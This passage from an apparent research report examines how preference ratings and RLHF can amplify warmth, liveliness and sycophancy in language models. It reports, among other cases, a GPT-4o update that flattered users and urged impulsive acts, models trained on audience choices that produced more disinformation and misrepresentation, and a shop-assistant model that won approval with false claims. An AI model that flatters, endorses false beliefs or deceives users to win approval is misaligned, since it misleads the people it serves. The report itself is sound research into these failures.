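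The overall disagreement rate of 52% is hard to interpret. Surge does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers disagreed about facts or about taste. The meaning of the rate also depends on which options the reviewers had. If they could only pick one of two answers, choosing at random would produce about the same rate. If they could also declare a tie or reject both, as Arena voters can, reviewers who chose at random in the same proportions as the voters would disagree 71% of the time.

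Surge also says that voters spend two seconds on each choice and reward emojis. It gives no evidence for the two-second figure, and the estimates above suggest that almost half of voters dislike emojis. Its claim that longer answers win has much better support.

### Varying accuracy, tone and novelty separately

None of these studies varied accuracy, emotional tone and novelty independently. An experimenter could do so by writing several answers to the same question. For someone who asks how to stop bread from going stale, the content might be:

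| | Familiar | Novel to most readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Wrap it well and freeze what you won't eat soon. | Keep it out of the fridge, where starch hardens faster than at room temperature. |
| Inaccurate | Put it in the fridge, where it will stay soft for longer. | Store it beside a ripe banana, which gives off a gas that keeps bread soft. |

Writing each piece of advice in a plain and a warm version gives eight answers, all of which should have about the same length and formatting. Raters would see random pairs of them, and a regression would estimate

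log-odds of winning = *a* × accuracy + *t* × tone + *n* × novelty

where each trait is the difference between the two answers. The ratio *t*/*a* is the exchange rate between tone and accuracy, and *n*/*a* is the one for novelty. Because the experimenter wrote the errors, nobody has to rely on a language model to find them, though independent readers should still check the warm versions.

The design could also show whether warmth hides errors. Suppose the accurate answer wins 75% of the time when both answers are plain, but 65% when both are warm. The two answers in each comparison match in tone, so the drop would mean that warmth had made accuracy count for less. Giving some raters a list of the errors, as suggested earlier, would then show whether the other raters had missed the errors or noticed them but not minded.

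Such an experiment would have to be large. If raters prefer a warm answer to an otherwise identical plain one 51% of the time, as Fradkin and colleagues' estimate implies, researchers would need about 20,000 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 53%, they would need about 2,200. The answers should also cover many questions, since a single example might be unusually funny.

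Novelty depends on the reader, so the experimenter should also ask raters after each choice which claims they had seen before. An analyst could then compare the same answer's win rate between raters who had seen its claims before and those who hadn't.

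## What happens to models trained or selected on these preferences?

Training on preference labels can turn a weak preference into a large change in a model's behaviour. In three well-known cases at Meta and OpenAI, models were strikingly enthusiastic, flattering or prone to mentioning goblins. These cases are directly relevant to tone and whimsy, but only the flattery has a documented link to users' feedback. Experiments on warmth and on winning over audiences are better controlled, but they trained models on rewritten text or the choices of simulated people, so their evidence about human preference labels is indirect.

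### Why a weak preference can have a large effect

Training multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty for drifting from the original model (see the first section). According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula applies when the reward comes from an automatic correctness check instead of human preferences.

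Suppose that the original model's answers to a prompt vary in some trait, *t*, along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each point of the trait adds *w* to the reward. After training, the answers follow the curve

exp(−(*t* − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(*wt*/β)

Multiplied out, this is another normal curve with the same spread but a new mean:

new mean = μ + *w*σ²/β

The shift depends on the square of the spread, so a trait that varies widely can move much further than one that raters care about more. In the first section's worked example, a point of accuracy had a weight of 1.0 and a point of liveliness 0.5. If answers vary three times as much in liveliness as in accuracy, the shifts are:

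| Trait | Weight (*w*) | Spread (σ) | Shift in the mean | Reward gained at β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25/β | 0.25 |
| Liveliness | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125/β | 0.56 |

Liveliness increases 4.5 times as much as accuracy and accounts for 69% of the gain in reward, although raters give it half as much weight as accuracy. A developer who watched only the reward would see a clear improvement, but not that most of it came from livelier writing.

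How much a model's answers vary matters because training makes some of the answers it already writes more common. A model may have only one answer to a factual question, right or wrong, but be able to phrase it in any tone.

The formula predicts the ratio between two shifts better than their sizes. At β = 0.1, it predicts that liveliness would shift by 11 points, or 7.5 standard deviations. The original model would almost never write such answers, so the reward model could not have learned how people judge them.

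The table also assumes that accuracy and liveliness vary independently. If livelier answers tend to be less accurate, rewarding liveliness also pulls accuracy down:

shift in accuracy = (1.0 × 0.5² + 0.5 × covariance of accuracy and liveliness) / β

With a correlation of −0.4, the covariance is −0.3 and accuracy rises by only 0.10/β. If the correlation is more negative than about −0.67, accuracy falls even though it has the greater weight.

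*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result that doesn't require normal distributions. Under light training, a trait shifts in proportion to its covariance with the reward across the original model's answers. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of original answers that have it. So a given reward for jokes will at first raise the share of answers with jokes about 25 times as fast in a model that jokes half the time as in one that jokes 1% of the time.

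A bias towards agreement has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses a user's false beliefs. Under stronger training, however, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can dominate, so a trait can spread even if answers with it score worse on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreeing with a false belief over correcting it, and that this difference in reward predicted which way the model's behaviour drifted.

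### Choosing the version that voters like best

A developer can get a similar result without training on votes. Suppose it has ten finished versions of a model, which differ in accuracy and liveliness by the amounts in the table. It tests them all on Arena and releases the most popular. If the votes measure each version's appeal exactly, the winner will on average be 0.43 points more accurate and 1.92 points livelier than a typical version, which is again a ratio of 4.5.

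The best-known case of a special Arena version is Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model's weights on 5 April 2025, but Arena was then using a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The Arena version's answers were longer and more enthusiastic, as noted earlier. In nearly every pair of answers that Findeis and colleagues compared, it also engaged more actively with the user and used more personal pronouns. The released version more often used formal language and kept more strictly to the requested format.

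The comparison doesn't show how the Arena version acquired these traits. Meta might have trained it on votes, chosen it from many candidates, or deliberately given it an exuberant personality.

Models may come to reflect these preferences partly because developers select among candidates using Arena scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combining records of about two million votes on 243 models. They found that Arena let some developers test several anonymous versions at once and publish only the best score. They counted 27 anonymous models from Meta in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

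Private testing can raise a developer's score in two ways. One is luck. A score based on a limited number of votes is partly noise, so the highest of many scores is usually too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. With such margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, about the same as the lead that answers with a very positive tone had in an earlier calculation.

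The other way is to find a version that voters really prefer. Two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well on internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This gap could also be partly luck. But votes collected after release would gradually correct a lucky score, while a version chosen because voters like its style would keep its advantage.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of testing many versions, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The paper discloses that several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

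Votes and prompts from Arena are also useful for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on equal-sized mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Other tests showed little benefit. The team calls this overfitting to Arena, but the model may also have learned to handle the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make. The experiment shows that developers can train for Arena, but not which traits models gain from it, because nobody measured whether the answers became warmer or funnier.

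### A model that users liked too much

The clearest case of user feedback changing a model's manner is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The model was responding to users' emotions by intensifying them, which goes beyond a cheerful tone.

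OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 0.4 from the reward of a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.6. If the thumbs signal makes up a fraction *x* of the total, flattery changes the reward by

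−0.4 × (1 − *x*) + 0.6 × *x*

With *x* at 20%, flattery lowers the model's reward by 0.20. At 40% it has no effect, and at 50% it raises the reward by 0.10. A moderate change in the mixture can make training encourage a trait it used to discourage, even if users' tastes and the main signal stay the same.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. The model did well on automatic tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures overlap with the new reward signal, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. It has since called this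 the wrong decision and added tests of sycophancy to its launch process.

The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a model whose behaviour its developer considers harmful, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused that behaviour. OpenAI changed several parts of the training together, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a version trained without the new signal. It suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Users also give a thumbs-up to a single answer rather than choosing between two.

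### How goblins spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, usually as metaphors. Use of these words grew further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

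The instructions alone could have produced that concentration. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared pairs of outputs for the same task, one with "goblin" or "gremlin" and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

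The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The exponential formula would predict a proportional rise for a rare word if the reward had applied to both kinds of answer. The model seems to have learned the habit as a general way of writing, although it mentioned goblins far less often outside the Nerdy style.

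Reusing a model's own answers as training data can also keep a habit going. A model rewarded for playfulness mentions goblins more often, some of those answers become examples for further fine-tuning, and the resulting model is even more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and its answers mentioned goblins more often than those of GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since removed the reward, filtered the training data and instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid the creatures in Codex, its coding tool.

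OpenAI does not say that human raters preferred the goblins. The reward could have come from people's choices, a language model's judgement of what sounds nerdy, or both. The episode therefore shows how rewarded whimsy spreads, but not whether raters like it.

It is also a good example of the repetition problem described earlier, since OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be charming.

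### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

If warm answers tend to be less accurate, rewarding warmth will reduce accuracy, as the calculation with correlated traits showed. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this by directly changing the warmth of the training text. It is the published version of the 2025 warmth study mentioned in an earlier section.

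Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on warm rewrites of 3,667 answers from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They asked each model questions with known answers before and after fine-tuning.

Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase for plain questions was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

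The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user said:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.4 |
| The user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user expresses admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

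Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the text, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

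*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* challenges the conclusion with a different control. It tests three models of about eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One version kept ChatGPT's original wording, another made every answer warm, and a third matched the tone to the request, for example direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. The researchers also built warm and tone-matched versions of a set of 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the test questions.

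The table shows results averaged over the three models. Accuracy covers the trivia, misconception and medical tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. Honesty is the score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Training text | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in honesty (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT, original wording | −6.3 | −3 |
| ShareGPT, always warm | −5.9 | +5 |
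| ShareGPT, tone matched to the request | −5.8 | +20 |
| Closer to the tests, always warm | −0.6 | −15 |
| Closer to the tests, tone matched to the request | −1.9 | +2 |

When trained on ShareGPT, the models lost about as much accuracy with the original wording as with warm answers, so warmth can't explain the loss. Warm training on text that resembled the tests barely reduced their accuracy. This is strong evidence that the choice of training text can matter more than its tone, at least in small models.

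The honesty scores are less reassuring, because models trained to be warm everywhere scored lower than models with a matched tone in all six comparisons. On ShareGPT, however, the warm models scored higher than models trained on the original wording. The test has only 125 questions, and the matched version of the smaller dataset also taught models to be firm with users who wanted agreement, which could account for some of its advantage.

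Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models of 32 billion parameters or more, while the other team tested only small models, which any fine-tuning may damage more easily. Cold text also has a style of its own, and if its directness helps a model to be accurate, comparing warm with cold exaggerates how much warmth reduces accuracy. Training a large model on the original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations would resolve much of the disagreement.

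The effect of users' emotions is also uncertain. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* tested models by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary questions. The remarks made the models more honest in every configuration, but they never improved trivia scores and often reduced accuracy on medical reasoning. One untuned model sometimes referred people who sounded distressed to crisis services instead of answering their medical question.

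None of these fine-tuning experiments used a reward. The closest experiment to RLHF is a preliminary run in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, which trained one seven-billion-parameter model on a reward with terms for empathy, length and quality. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. We can't tell from one run on one model how much of the decline came from empathy.

### Training a model to win an audience

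El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the choices of a simulated audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 personas played by GPT-4o mini chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the personas' comments.

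Training made the messages more popular. With text feedback, the trained models' win rates against their untrained versions were 0.5 to 7.5 points above an even split. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 messages per task for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns average the relative change over both models and both methods, first for the original audience and then for a second one that El and Zou simulated from demographic details instead of biographies:

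| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Relative change, original audience | Relative change, second audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
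| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's share fell on the same task. Some of the other relative changes reflect only a few messages. For example, Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation means that about four more sales pitches in a thousand contained it.

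El and Zou acknowledge that the second audience gave mixed results. Populism and misrepresentation increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose slightly on average, but only because it rose for Qwen with text feedback. It fell for the other three combinations of model and method. The claim that competing for an audience consistently makes models less truthful is therefore too strong.

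Falsehoods were probably not the main reason the trained models won. Qwen's trained version wrote about three more false posts per hundred. Even if each of these had turned an even chance into a certain win, they would account for only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point rise in its win rate. In Llama's sales pitches, the extra misrepresentation could account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point rise. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the audience was mainly rewarding something else, such as a livelier style, and training on that preference may have increased falsehoods as a side effect. Fine-tuning could also have increased them regardless of which messages the audience preferred. El and Zou could test this by training a model on messages picked at random and checking whether its claims also become less accurate.

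People shown pairs of Llama's sales pitches also preferred the trained version, saying it would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated shoppers to predict which pitches people prefer. But El and Zou did not test whether people noticed or minded the false claims, and users who know a product could penalise those claims.

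Populism is the measure closest to emotional provocation, and it rose for both models with both audiences. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. The trained versions described the candidate as fighting an assault on it by the "radical progressive left", which gives readers an enemy and a reason to be angry. GPT-4o mini's personas chose such messages slightly more often, but El and Zou showed people only the sales pitches, so we don't know whether human voters would do the same.

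## Can better instructions and rating procedures keep raters on accuracy?

Some rating procedures help people judge facts, but no published experiment seems to have told raters to discount humour, excitement or surprise and measured the result. Developers have mostly adopted written guidelines without testing them against alternatives. Researchers have tested rater training, help with fact-checking and delayed feedback, but none of those tests varied the tone of an answer, so the evidence on emotion and novelty is indirect.

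### What developers tell raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of a model whose raters were given detailed guidelines. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from labels collected under different priorities from those used to judge the finished model.

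Even under the evaluation rules, raters were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. They were also to mark down answers that rambled or accepted a false premise. The printed instructions call for kindness and respect but contain no rule about jokes, enthusiasm or surprise.

NVIDIA gave its raters a stricter order of priorities for the dataset that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters had to consider first whether an answer followed the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They were to search the internet when unsure of a fact. When a question had no definite answer, they were to prefer an answer that expressed uncertainty, a rule that works against the usual dislike of hedging. If two answers tied on everything else, raters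 were to choose the shorter one.

Raters also recorded how strongly they preferred the winner. They could call it "slightly better" only if the answers did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, which left formatting, clarity and personal taste. Slight preferences made up 33% of all the combined labels, and 78% of the labels had a winner. If raters kept to the rule, roughly 43% of the labels with a winner record something other than accuracy. (The figure is rough because each label averages three people's scores.)

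A developer who knows the strength of each preference can give weak ones less weight. When the team weighted each label by its strength, a reward model's score rose from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a test made of answer pairs with a known better answer. RewardBench doesn't measure sensitivity to tone.

For the larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had raters score each of two answers from 1 to 5 on HelpSteer's five scales before comparing them. The comparison had to agree with the helpfulness scores. Raters could use a search engine but not AI tools, and length was not normally supposed to affect their choice directly. They also had to weigh errors by importance. For example, if someone asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets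 both right.

### Do raters' written reasons show that the rules worked?

NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer2 had to justify each choice in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check which traits the justifications covered. It found that raters discussed correctness in 61% of them, but stylistic traits such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9%. Raters mentioned how engaging an answer was in 2.7%, how entertaining in 1.0% and how funny in 0.5%. The team takes this as a sign that its guidance kept raters on substance.

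That conclusion requires a comparison group without the guidance, and there was none. Raters who know which reasons count under the guidelines have an incentive to leave out others. They may also be unaware of what influenced them. A rater who found an answer more convincing because it was cheerful would sincerely write that it was more accurate. If few answers contained jokes, few justifications would mention them, regardless of the raters' tastes.

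The HelpSteer3 justifications give some reason to doubt that raters follow every rule. About 31% contain a word such as "concise" or "detailed", although length was normally not supposed to matter. But "detailed" can also describe a more complete answer, and such word counts are unreliable. The two NVIDIA papers report length words in 4.0% and 46.5% of the same HelpSteer2 justifications.

NVIDIA tested one part of its procedure, the removal of disagreements. For HelpSteer2 it collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three closest, and dropped the pair if those were still far apart. Without these steps, the best reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.3. Such a filter removes pairs where raters disagree because of a joke, but it keeps those where nearly all of them prefer a wrong answer because it is funny.

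### Scoring interest separately from truth

Google instead had replies from its chatbot LaMDA rated in separate tasks for how interesting and how grounded they were. *LaMDA* (2022) describes one task in which crowdworkers judged whether a reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. A reply counted as interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful, which is close to what this report calls liveliness. Groundedness concerns whether reliable sources support the reply's claims.

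With both scores, a developer can see when a chatbot has become more interesting without becoming better supported. A single overall choice would count a gain in either interest or support as an improvement. The separation was incomplete because raters also had to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense.

Separate scales help only if raters can judge each one independently, and a good general impression may raise every score. In the social dialogue study of *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Hardy, Paranjape and colleagues used LaMDA's questions to compare chatbots. TextDavinci came first for fluency, sensibleness, humanness, interestingness and quality, but an older model gave more specific replies. TextDavinci may have been better in all five ways, or a general impression may have raised all five scores.

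*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar pattern from earlier work on HelpSteer2, where raters' scores for correctness agreed almost perfectly with their scores for overall quality. We would expect this if raters cared mainly about correctness, but also if they scored whatever they liked as correct.

A leak of this kind can hide the very bias that the scales are supposed to reveal. Suppose that each point of liveliness adds *h* points to the correctness score:

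correctness score = accuracy + *h* × liveliness

In the report's first worked example, an answer's utility was 1.0 × accuracy + 0.5 × liveliness. Replacing accuracy with the score gives

utility = 1.0 × correctness score + (0.5 − *h*) × liveliness

If *h* is 0.2, an analyst who holds the correctness score constant will estimate the weight of liveliness at 0.3 instead of 0.5. If *h* is 0.5, the estimate will be zero, and the analyst would report that raters ignore liveliness even though each point of it still adds half a logit.

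Assigning each trait to a different rater, or at least to a separate task, stops one person's overall impression of an answer from influencing all its scores. But a rater who scores only accuracy still reads the same charming answer, and may be too generous about its facts. It would be safer to extract the claims, rewrite them in plain words and have fact-checkers judge only those.

### Training raters and rewording the question

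In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters can learn to choose by a given standard. Their raters compared the paths of a vehicle on a grid rather than written answers. The vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. A rater can judge a path by the points collected along it, or by how close its moves come to the best ones. A path that detours for a coin can look good by the first standard but bad by the second.

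The experimenters used examples and practice to teach one group of ten people the first standard and another ten the second. Both groups then followed their standard more closely than ten people without this training (p < 0.01). When the team repeated the training and then switched people to a different game, only the simpler standard, counting points, carried over. The team suspects that the harder standard tired people out. Long guidelines for judging chatbot answers could tire raters in the same way.

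Rewording the question had less effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards counting points (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, one new wording significantly shifted choices towards a standard it was not meant to promote.

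These results are less certain than they appear from the p-values. Most participants made about 50 choices each, and the tests treat those choices as independent, so they give little information about how much people differ. Following a standard more closely also didn't guarantee a better result. The reward function learned from raters trained to count points led to worse play than the one learned from untrained raters.

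The experimenters had also taught every participant the true value of each move, coin and goal. Raters of chatbot answers usually lack this kind of knowledge, so training could persuade them to prioritize accuracy without helping them tell which answer is more accurate.

### Help with checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested ways to supply that knowledge. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and so did an AI model that could search the web. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and the raters' majority verdict 80.6%.

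The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, higher than either alone.

The team then showed raters different parts of the AI's research, with about 72 people in each group. On the uncertain sentences, individual raters working unaided were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's conclusion, were right 73.3% of the time. The evidence improved accuracy when the AI's hidden verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than the evidence-only group when the AI was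 right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

In a further round, combining the AI with evidence-assisted raters brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% from the first round, when the raters were newer to the task, so practice may explain part of the gain. By the last round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer helped by then, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its research made raters less accurate.

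*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found more signs of over-reliance. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks that included factual questions, deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time. This fell to 61.7% when an AI suggested up to three answers with reasons, and rose to 64.5% when an AI split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

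Raters also lost some independent judgement, which these averages do not show. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, the majority of raters was right 36.7% of the time without its suggestions and only 20.6% of the time with them. The other method, which used Gemini, produced a similar fall. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with suggestions, although the assisting model could not search the web for that set, which probably made its advice worse. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause.

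Raters in both studies judged whether something was true or right, not which answer they liked. Help of this kind could make accuracy count for more in a preference label, but it would not change any taste for lively answers. The results also support showing raters evidence rather than an AI's conclusions, since a persuasive explanation can mislead them just as a persuasive answer can.

### Asking again after the consequences

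Some errors become obvious only when a person acts on an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a customer who needs an 8K television. A chatbot falsely says two of the models on offer qualify, and the customer is happy until the television arrives. To catch such errors, the team simulates what happens next and shows it to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

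They trained two versions of a small Llama model as shop assistants. The training feedback came from a larger Llama playing the customer, who judged one version straight after the conversation and the other after a simulated outcome. The team then tested both on 200 people, with 100 using each version. These people gave one rating after the conversation and another after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

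| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. People initially rated the two assistants almost equally, even though one had led many of them into bad purchases.

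Of these procedures, this one comes closest to addressing emotion, because the worse assistant won approval by raising false hopes. But the two versions made different claims, so the experiment did not isolate tone. None of the training feedback came from people. The method also needs an outcome that someone can observe or simulate. A buyer can find out whether a television has an 8K screen, but a false statement about medieval history may never affect the reader.

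The same idea could help with jokes that become tiresome with repetition. A developer could show raters several conversations that use the same joke, then an answer that uses it again, and record whether they still prefer the answer.

### Experts, paid annotators and volunteers

How much a developer can ask of raters depends on who they are:

| Raters | Example | What the developer can ask for | Main drawbacks |
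| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | HelpSteer3's science and coding raters | Relevant degrees or work experience, plus everything in the next row | Scarce and expensive; each can judge only some subjects |
| Paid generalists | InstructGPT's contractors, DeepMind's online participants | Training, written reasons, fact-checking, repeat judgements | Cost rises with the time spent checking; limited knowledge |
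| Volunteers | Arena, compar:IA | Usually just a vote | Self-selected, untrained and free to leave |

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the French government's voting site had collected more than 250,000 votes from volunteers by February 2026, without paying them or requiring an account. Its designers deliberately kept the effort low, and a compulsory fact-check would probably drive many visitors away. The site still pays for the models' answers, and Termignon and colleagues warn that the results depend on who chooses to take part.

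When DeepMind's raters checked sentences carefully, they got through about 25 an hour in the first round and 14 an hour on the harder sentences. At those speeds, checking two answers with five factual sentences each would take 24 to 42 minutes. With three raters per pair, one preference label would take about one to two hours of paid work.

It is unclear how much expertise protects raters from being swayed by an appealing style. Experts in MultiPref were somewhat less swayed by long answers than other annotators. HelpSteer3's science raters used words about correctness in 62% of their justifications, compared with 49% for raters of general prompts. That difference may partly reflect the prompts, since correctness matters more in science questions than in requests for a story.

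### The missing experiment

An instruction about tone would be fairly simple to test. An experimenter could show two groups of raters the same pairs of equally accurate answers, one cheerful and one plain, and tell only one group to ignore cheerfulness. If the cheerful answer normally wins 53% of the time and the instruction lowers that to 50%, the test would need about 4,350 independent comparisons in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

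The test should include prompts that call for lively responses, because raters who have just read a warning about jokes might mark down a good joke that the user asked for. If an instruction removed the bias on tax questions but made the labels for comedy much less accurate, it would need different wording for different prompts.

### Whose taste do strict instructions measure?

Detailed instructions may replace the raters' taste with the instruction writers' own. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers' rankings of answers, with a loose cut-off of 75% agreement. NVIDIA's rule that the shorter answer wins a tie is also a preference, and many readers would choose the longer one.

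Much of the disagreement between raters comes from taste. Zhang and colleagues found that differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. An instruction that made all raters agree about length would make the labels look more reliable but hide the fact that readers want different things.

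Telling raters to check facts imposes less of anyone's taste than telling them what style to prefer. Whether Spain won the championship doesn't depend on who wrote the guidelines, and raters can look it up. But someone still has to decide that naming the wrong winner is a worse error than naming the wrong city.

Giving raters no instructions also influences their labels, because some will take "better" to mean more enjoyable. A developer could instead ask one group which answer is more accurate and another which they would rather read, and keep both sets of labels. Someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each set, but others could see that choice and dispute it.

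## Can a reward model be made to ignore emotional tone and novelty?

Researchers can make a reward model much less sensitive to a trait they can measure, and most have worked on length. Only one of the corrections below explicitly includes emotional tone, and its post-correction results combine tone with other traits. None of the experiments tested humour or novelty, so the evidence for those two is indirect. Even if researchers could measure tone better, a good reward model shouldn't ignore it on every prompt.

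### Giving the trait its own output

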